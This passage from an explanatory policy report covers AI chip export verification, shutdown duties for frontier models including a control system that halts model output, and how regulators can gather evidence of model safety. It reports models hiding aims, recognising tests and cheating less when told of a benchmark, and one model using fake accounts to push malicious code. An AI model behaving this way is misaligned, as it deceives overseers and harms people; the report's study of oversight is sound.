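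Critics thought 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters replied that the chips needed no redesign. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, pointed to Nvidia documents showing that the processors already contained the necessary key. IAPS estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months, which would just meet the deadline.

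The US Congress bill *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) also includes a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls, which would let exporters make larger and faster shipments to more countries. If BIS can check where chips are, it has less reason to refuse a sale for fear that they will be smuggled.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). News reports differ on whether the vote was 42–0 or by voice, and the announcement gives no count. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

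The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year instead of 180 days and lets it choose the method. The definition of a "chip security mechanism" quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible methods.

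If the law leaves the method open, inspectors can count chips that can't sign a challenge or that a customer keeps offline for good reason. The Commerce Department could also begin with inspections while engineers test electronic checks, then switch methods without an amendment from Congress.

The Chip Security Act calls for "reliable verification" without setting a method or an error rate. The 1970 exhaust limits also left the method open, but they set a figure to meet. Under the Act, the Commerce Department could accept legal attestations, which are statements signed by a company, not cryptographic signatures from a chip. A smuggler's shell company would be willing to sign a false one. CSET's four criteria would be a better test, and CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all of them.

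Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. A buyer who knows when inspectors are coming has time to hide or rearrange things, so the department would do well to require random visits.

The committee's version also has a feasibility clause, which requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". The American clause ties feasibility to the date of enactment, while the EU's marking rule gets stricter as the technology improves. The fixed date makes it hard for the department to demand an untested invention, but an exporter could also argue that the law never requires a method that becomes practical after that date.

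### The bill's progress by December 2026

House and Senate leaders decided to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

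The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that day that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on 9 December, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law, 19 months after Cotton introduced it.

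One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would address the rental problem that location checks can't solve. In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned that location checks make sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this might not last. If the whole package passes, there will be much less reason for that worry. A stricter ban on legal sales may also make smuggling more profitable.

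### Should a feasibility review have come before the law?

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked the House committee to reconsider the bill. They wanted a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, and warned that tracking requirements might cost too much and still fail. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

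A review could have answered some useful questions. Engineers could measure how quickly each model of chip signs a challenge, try to extract its key, and find out how often honest owners fail to reply. This last figure matters a great deal. Suppose that companies have exported a million chips and smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them. If a check flags 95% of the diverted chips and 1% of the others, BIS will get 19,000 correct alerts and 9,800 false ones. If it flags 5% of the others, the false alerts rise to 49,000 and outnumber the correct ones by more than two to one. These numbers are invented, but a trial could supply real ones. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to create work for about ten more BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031, and ten people can't chase 49,000 false alarms. (Many alerts would come from the same data centres, so the number of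 investigations would be smaller.)

The review could also set a common standard. If Nvidia and its competitors each designed their own challenge and reply, BIS would need a separate system for each company's chips, just as checking for AI watermarks now requires a separate detector for each type of watermark.

Supporters answer that nobody can prove a control works at global scale until someone deploys it. They have a point, because a laboratory can't reproduce thousands of data centres, unreliable networks and smugglers who adapt once they learn how the check works. A legislature that demanded such proof before acting would never get it. Los Angeles County had the same problem with exhaust controls. Chip companies, like the carmakers then, have a reason to keep calling the control untested.

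Still, there were options between a worldwide mandate and no deployment. A company can test location checks on a few thousand chips, then a few hundred thousand. Congress could also have asked for the industry's review in July 2025 while continuing to work on the bill. Seventeen months passed before the negotiated text appeared, which should have been long enough for both. In that time, CSET did much of the necessary comparison and published it without a government mandate.

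The revised bill partly accommodates the industry groups. It lets the Commerce Department rely on physical inspections, which are feasible, and gives it a year to work out the rest. The case for a review was fairly strong against a duty to locate every chip electronically within 180 days, but it's much weaker against the version the committee approved. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that could be in place in about a year, which fits the new deadline. The bill also requires BIS to report to Congress on how well the mechanisms work, so lawmakers would get evidence from actual use.

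### Nvidia's position and the fear of back doors

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

Nvidia did not endorse the Chip Security Act in 2025, although it said its processors could already gather the data needed for location checks. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of the technical requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account alone would not be conclusive.

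Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, is better evidence. It lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US to use it. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors.

Location checks are no longer untested, since 100,000 chips now use them, but those chips belong to customers who agreed to install the tool, and smugglers presumably did not. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or, according to Voltgrid News, what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that, according to Nvidia, work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 belongs to an older generation, so to cover many of the chips already abroad, Nvidia would have to extend the tool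 or regulators would need another method.

Nvidia's main objection has been about trust. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its processors in 2025, the company said that they contained no "kill switches" or back doors (hidden ways into a system), and argued that both were bad ideas. If engineers build a back door for the US government, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service might find it too. Foreign customers may also suspect that any feature that reports to an American regulator could do more than disclosed.

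Delay-based verification needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. The chip signs a random number, and the server uses the reply to identify the chip and estimate its distance. The server doesn't need to see the customer's data and can't turn the chip off. The security objection still has some merit, because new firmware can contain mistakes and attackers can probe a channel that accepts outside messages. Independent experts could examine the firmware before customers install it, and a feasibility review could also have included that examination.

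These assurances may not persuade Beijing, which in July 2026 denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the checks are meant to keep the chips out of China, so its approval matters less than that of legal buyers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. If those buyers come to see American chips as surveillance devices, some may turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. In 2025 Huawei was still far behind in chip quality and production volume, which gave American lawmakers some room to impose conditions that customers dislike.

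## Duties to shut down or block a model

A location check shows roughly where an AI chip is, but it can't stop the model running on it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down. The bill's drafters soon ran into the problem that some developers publish their models for anyone to copy.

### Why a developer can't recall a model

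A trained model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the developer keeps the file on servers it owns or rents, users send their requests to the model over the internet, and the developer can stop the model for everybody by refusing the requests or turning off the servers.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer without an internet connection, so the developer cannot shut it down remotely. A developer could supply software that asks for permission before each session, but users can delete that check or run the weights with different software. The developer can also withdraw the licence, sue people who keep using the model if it can find them, and ask websites to stop offering the file. But if 50,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it when asked, 500 still have it,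 and any one of them can upload it again.

A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it still controls, so it cannot shut down a copy made by someone who steals a closed model's weights. SB 1047 therefore needed its cybersecurity duties as well as its shutdown duty.

On the readiness scale, shutting down a hosted model is currently deployable, while recalling downloaded copies is speculative at best. An off-switch built into AI chips might stop some of those copies from running, but it would need new hardware.

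### How California narrowed the duty

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models of similar ability. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", unless it could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities in advance. A full shutdown meant that the model, "including all copies and derivative models", stopped running on every computer in the possession of "a person", which the bill defined as any individual, company or other group. Read literally, the duty required developers to be able to stop copies on other people's computers.

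No developer that published its weights could have done this. Read literally, the bill would in effect have banned open release of the models it covered. Wiener rejected that reading. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said the shutdown duty applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to amend the bill to make this clear.

An amended text from April, California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), still had the original definition. Legislators then changed it three times over the summer.

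| Version | What a full shutdown had to stop | Copies that other people had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The model, its copies and its derivatives on computers held by "a person" | Covered, if read literally |
| 5 June | The same, on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a large computing cluster | Exempt if released under an open licence |
| 18 June, committee draft | Training, the model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Exempt, though the draft did not say whose copy of "the model" it meant |
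| August, as passed | Training, and models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Exempt |

The June exemption applied to models that people obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated, meaning an open licence that anyone can accept without asking. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the wording was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. The committee replaced it with a simpler test of control. It explained that developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model. It also assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

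The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied the test of control to both the model and its derivatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### What the narrower duty gave up

A company could meet the final version of the shutdown duty even if copies of its model kept running elsewhere. Suppose two companies discover that their models can help people attack a power grid. One hosts its model and complies by stopping it the same day. The other has published its weights, so it complies by turning off its own servers, while thousands of copies keep working.

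The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection in *SB 1047 is weakened*, a commentary on the June amendments. He thought the bill had always been meant to exempt copies outside the developer's control, and that critics had misread it. But he argued that open weights "cannot comply with the actual safety need", so the exemption undermined the purpose of the rule. The amendments similarly limited the duty to report safety incidents.

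He is right about the gap, but the amendments removed an implicit ban on publishing weights, not a working shutdown of downloaded copies, which nobody knew how to build. The final bill kept a narrower, explicit ban on releasing a model in any form if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This was a better rule for open models, since it applied while the developer could still decide not to publish. However, it depended on somebody judging the danger correctly in advance, and the bill would have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance.

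Another duty in the bill may also have been impossible to meet. Developers had to take reasonable care to put in safeguards that would stop modified versions of their models from causing critical harm, including versions that other people had fine-tuned. Responsibility passed to the person doing the fine-tuning only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 30% of the compute in the smallest models the bill covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By those figures, someone could start to change the model with a dataset one 65-millionth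 the size of its original training data.

The bill also required companies that operated large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. A cloud company could have used this ability to stop a downloaded copy that was outside the developer's control. But the duty covered only clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and only customers who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. A few servers with eight chips each can run even a very large model, so most people with a downloaded copy would have used too little compute for the duty to apply.

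California's legislators were more cautious in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended a successor bill, SB 53, to require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee stressed that the bill did not require them to have that ability.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

Interest in shutdown duties revived in August 2026, after AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were involved in security incidents. Members of Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

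SB 1047 had required a "prompt" shutdown without giving a time. OpenAI's later *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the wider safeguards around this system, including isolated environments for models in research and close monitoring of models that staff use.

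The halt works by withdrawing permission. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model under test, and they alert staff or pause the job depending on how serious a problem is. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next asks the model to generate something, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that the halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking afresh on every request. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

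If somebody turns off Control Room or tampers with it, or if it breaks down, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the system is working again. A model that disabled it would therefore stop itself. By November the system covered all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, and the company was extending it to others.

Thirty-five seconds is a fairly long time for a model. At 100 tokens a second, one copy could write 3,500 tokens before it stopped, enough for a long series of computer commands, and a job may run thousands of copies at once. The 35 seconds also start when someone decides to intervene, so they exclude the time it takes to notice the problem. A halt cannot undo what the model has already done, and any ordinary program the model has started on someone else's server will keep running.

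凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's public services have a separate, more centralised design and their own shutdown procedures. Stopping a public service may be technically easier, but it is a harder decision because customers depend on it. The final version of SB 1047 required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. If hospitals used a model to schedule operations, for example, the developer would want to warn them or have a replacement ready, and either would take longer than 35 seconds.

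A regulator could verify a shutdown duty for hosted models quite easily. An inspector could order an unannounced halt of a test job, time it, and then disable the control system to check that output stops. The law could set a maximum delay, just as the exhaust limits set a maximum in grams per mile. It would also need to specify which jobs the control system must cover, since a job that never registers with the system would not stop.

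### How Europe's ban treats open models

The EU's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026. It does not require a supplier to be able to shut down every copy of a model it has released.

Suppliers need safeguards even for systems they did not intend to produce such images. The legal text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), limits this duty to systems that can produce them "without requiring significant technical modification". It also requires suppliers to correct misuse that they observe or others report.

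The European Union adds in the preamble that safeguards must demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even if they already match the state of the art. This makes the ban stricter than an ordinary feasibility clause, such as the one in the marking rule. If a company's safeguards are the best available but still fail too often, it should not put the system on the market. Withholding the system is enough to comply, so the company does not have to invent a better filter.

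Which corrective measures are reasonable depends on the system, including "its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". If users find a way around the filter on a company's website, the company can fix the filter for everyone at once. It may also be expected to track and report misuse. A developer that has published a model's weights can release a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it can't make anyone switch.

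Like California's, this concession leaves a developer that gives up control of its model with less to correct afterwards. The EU's rule on prevention partly makes up for it. Suppose a company publishes an image generator with a separate filter that blocks nude pictures. A user can disable the filter by deleting a line of code, which hardly seems a significant technical modification, so the company would probably be in breach. If the company had instead removed nude pictures from the training data, the user would have to collect such pictures and retrain the model, which looks much more like a significant modification. The preamble lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards, and for open models it may be one of the few that satisfy the law.

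The ban's reach will depend largely on how authorities interpret "significant". Retraining an image generator on a few dozen photographs once required some expertise, but free software now automates most of the process. If authorities treat easy retraining as insignificant, developers of open image models will have to meet a very demanding standard, but if they treat all retraining as significant, the ban will not cover one of the most obvious ways to misuse these models.

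Users who get round a system's safeguards to make the images also break the ban, except for private, non-professional users, whom the AI Act does not cover. Those users may still be breaking criminal law, and the European Union notes that the ban does not prevent their prosecution. Authorities can enforce the law against users without recalling the model, but this works better for a crime with a visible product and an identifiable victim than for a danger on the scale that worried California, because punishment would then come too late.

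### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to build any lasting safeguard into them. Refusal training changes the weights so that the model turns down dangerous requests, but the model usually keeps the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning can therefore remove the refusals with little compute. Removing dangerous material from the training data should last longer, because the model never acquires that knowledge.

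The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the predecessor, probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The company therefore still published a model far more capable of hacking than its last one. The lost ability may also be easy to restore, since a user can retrain the model on public material about cyberattacks.

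Filtering seems to work better for abilities that depend on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. However, the experiment used small models, and a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool.

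Researchers have also tried to make weights resist retraining directly. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model's weights so that the attacks would fail. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al.) tested this and similar defences and found that modest changes to an attack could defeat safeguards that had seemed durable. Developers can deploy data filtering now, but a safeguard that reliably resists a determined attacker still requires R&D.

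A rule could set a limit that engineers know how to test. For instance, it could require a model's dangerous abilities to stay below a given score after retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant material. Attackers could use other methods or more retraining than the test does, so the regulator would need to let independent experts choose their own methods and to raise the number of tokens as retraining gets cheaper. The developer would have to pass before publishing the weights, because a later failure could not be repaired.

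Lawmakers could also require developers to host a model for some time before releasing its weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, twelve days after launch. Until then, it could have withdrawn the model if users had found a serious danger. Twelve days gives outsiders little time to test a model. Some dangers appear only after people have modified the weights, so testers would also need access to the weights during the waiting period.

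## Evidence that a frontier model is safe

Testers with pre-release access to a model can find out whether it is able to attack a power grid by telling it to attack a simulated one. It is much harder to find out whether the model has a hidden aim, a goal that its developer did not intend and the model conceals, and no existing test can rule one out. Recent laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) require developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and a hidden aim is one of the main ways that could happen.

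### What Europe and California require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP belongs in this group. The developer must evaluate the model by standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Article 55 does not name any particular test. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail and makes loss of control one of four risks that signatories always have to assess. (The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.)

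California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, for instance by evading its developer's control, to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, if any did.

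The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance with the bill | None, but the developer must disclose any use of outside evaluators |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop copies it controls | No duty |
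| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | For a first violation that causes harm, 10% of the cost of the training compute | $1 million per violation |

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, complain that California "kept the claims and dropped the teeth". This is mostly fair, but overstated. They wrongly say that SB 53 has no civil penalties. They also describe SB 1047's audits as safety determinations by third parties, when the auditors would only have checked whether a company had complied with the bill. An auditor could have approved a company that followed its testing plan even if the tests could not detect a hidden aim in the model.

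California gave up an outside check on whether companies do what they claim. A company that lies about its tests still breaks SB 53, but the state will probably find out only if an employee reports it, and the law protects employees who do.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it. Without this exemption, developers would have a reason not to run such tests. But it also means a model could repeatedly deceive testers in these tests without the company having to report an incident, although the results should appear in the company's published summary.

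### The audit gap

Most of the evidence that governments have about frontier models comes from behavioural tests, in which testers give a model a task, then record and judge what it writes and does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, used such tests to check whether early versions of Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage safety research. In one test, AISI gave the models research tasks and looked for unprompted sabotage. In another, it started them partway through an attempt at sabotage to see whether they would continue.

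Seth and Sankarapu object that a model that hides its aim throughout a test produces the same results as a model with no such aim. More tests may catch a model that sometimes reveals its aim, but they cannot distinguish one that never does from a model without the aim. They call a safety claim *fragile* if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may well be true, but regulators risk treating it as better supported than it is.

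The audit gap measures how far outside checkers are from the access they need. It uses five levels of access. At the lowest, behavioural access, a checker can only question the model and read its answers. Above that come the developer's documents, then a partial view of the model's internal activity ("grey-box" access), then the full weights, training data and training process ("white-box" access). The highest level is inspection by a state using its legal powers. For each rule, *A* is the level that the rule's accepted evidence assumes, and *V* is the highest level that independent evaluators routinely get under voluntary agreements. If *V* is lower than *A*, the distance between them is the audit gap.

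METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication of the review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future because the company has now offered METR staff much wider access. But reviewers who see only the developer's account can find bad reasoning in it but cannot tell whether a test result is wrong.

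### Rating 21 laws and guidelines

Seth and Sankarapu rated 21 documents green, amber or red. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four, including the vetoed SB 1047, were included for comparison. Green means that evaluators can routinely check the claims a document calls for. Amber means that they could check them with more access under secure conditions. Red means that the necessary access is not in use at scale. Seth and Sankarapu discuss seven cases in detail.

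| Document | Access its evidence assumes | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify and related framework | Behavioural | Green for some claims, amber for others |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
| India's AI guidelines | Behavioural and documents | Amber |
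| Council of Europe's AI convention | Behavioural | Amber |
| OECD recommendation of 2019 | Behavioural | Amber |

Singapore gets the best rating because it requires less. Its AI Verify framework combines a questionnaire with tests of properties such as robustness and bias, which an outsider can measure from a model's answers.

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Article 55 and SB 53 assume the same access, so by the formal definition they should have the same rating. But SB 53 is rated red because Seth and Sankarapu think it assumes that developers can establish the absence of hidden objectives. The law only requires a company to carry out and publish a risk assessment, in which the company could honestly write that it cannot rule out hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of these laws deliberately regulate a company's process and not the result.

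They also checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal text, and they refer to four red rows, but their table has three. Both work for Lexsi Labs, an AI company that may have a commercial interest in what evidence regulators accept. None of this affects their main argument, because a model that conceals perfectly would pass a behavioural test under any of these laws.

### What a clean result is worth

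Suppose that 5% of frontier models have a hidden aim but behave perfectly whenever someone tests them, and that the other 95% have no hidden aim and also pass every behavioural test. A model that passes still has a 5% probability of having a hidden aim, because it would have passed either way.

Now add a probe, which is a small classifier that looks for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes as it works. Suppose that it flags 95% of the models with a hidden aim and 1% of the others. If the probe clears the model, the probability *P* of a hidden aim falls to about 0.3%:

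P = (0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.003

The numerator is the chance that a model has a hidden aim and the probe misses it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that a model has no hidden aim and the probe clears it. The table shows the same calculation for 10,000 models, 500 of which have a hidden aim.

| Evidence | Cleared models with a hidden aim | Cleared models without one | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean result |
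|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests, perfect concealment | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Behavioural tests that expose 40% of hidden aims | 300 | 9,500 | 3.1% |
| Probe that catches 50%, with 1% false alarms | 250 | 9,405 | 2.6% |
| Probe that catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 25 | 9,405 | 0.3% |

The 5% is invented, since nobody knows how many models have hidden aims. The probe's accuracy has some basis in a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, cited by Seth and Sankarapu, in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false alarm rate. But those figures are for single responses, and the example applies them to whole models. A model with a hidden aim might answer honestly almost all the time, and the probe would have nothing to detect in those answers. An auditor who ran the probe on 1,000 honest responses would also get about ten false alarms, so one flag wouldn't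 be enough to conclude that a model has a hidden aim.

The example also assumes that the probe works as well on a new model as it did in the experiment, and that the model has not learned to hide its deception from the probe. If it had, the probability after a clean result would rise back towards 5%.

The second row drops the assumption that models conceal hidden aims perfectly. If behavioural tests expose even some of the models with hidden aims, a clean result is some evidence that a model has none. The strength of that evidence depends on how well models can recognise a test.

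### Models that recognise a test

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and reject it, or behave the same way regardless, so the 96% figure is less serious than it looks. The figure would also mean little if the model wondered about being tested just as often in ordinary use, but earlier Claude models did so far less often. The newsletter article *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that tools that translate internal activity into text found unspoken suspicion of being tested in 16% of safety tests but in less than 1% of normal use.

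A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a problem for testers when it changes the model's behavior. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's scoring linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed. The results would look too good if the model took more care because it suspected a test, and could look too bad if it played along with an obviously artificial scenario.

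In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a built-in chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the older Fable 5.1, the added sentence made little difference, with the rate falling from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because the experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

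A model that cheats in 7% of runs has less than one chance in 1,000 of getting through 100 independent runs without cheating, so testers could expose it by repeating the test. But their estimate of how often it cheats when nobody mentions a benchmark would be too low, in this case by a factor of about five.

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the models improved because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested.

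A regulator can learn much more from a failed test than from a clean one, because bad results are easier to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think that the setting is simulated.

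Test awareness would matter less if monitors could rely on a model's written reasoning, since they could see any deception it planned there. In May 2026 AISI published a study of how oversight might get harder, based on 25 expert interviews and introduced in AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December its own tests showed this happening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. For instance, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

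### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's answers and written reasoning become less informative, auditors can look at its internal activity instead. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, but over the past year it has turned to work that should help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is concern that models will do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

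Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Smith and several colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Seth and Sankarapu count this change as part of a retreat from verification and treat Anthropic as the exception. Anthropic has now moved the same way, but "retreat" seems the wrong word. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving users needs a working detector but doesn't need a full explanation of the network.

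Seth and Sankarapu propose adding internal evidence to the voluntary tests that bodies such as AISI and METR already run. In their pilot, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with biological weapons, and support it in three ways. A probe would show that the model internally recognises such requests. Activation patching, which replaces the activity in one part of the network with activity from a different input, would identify the parts that cause the refusal. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show that the mechanism came from that training. They want all three to agree because a probe alone might detect something that accompanies refusal without causing it.

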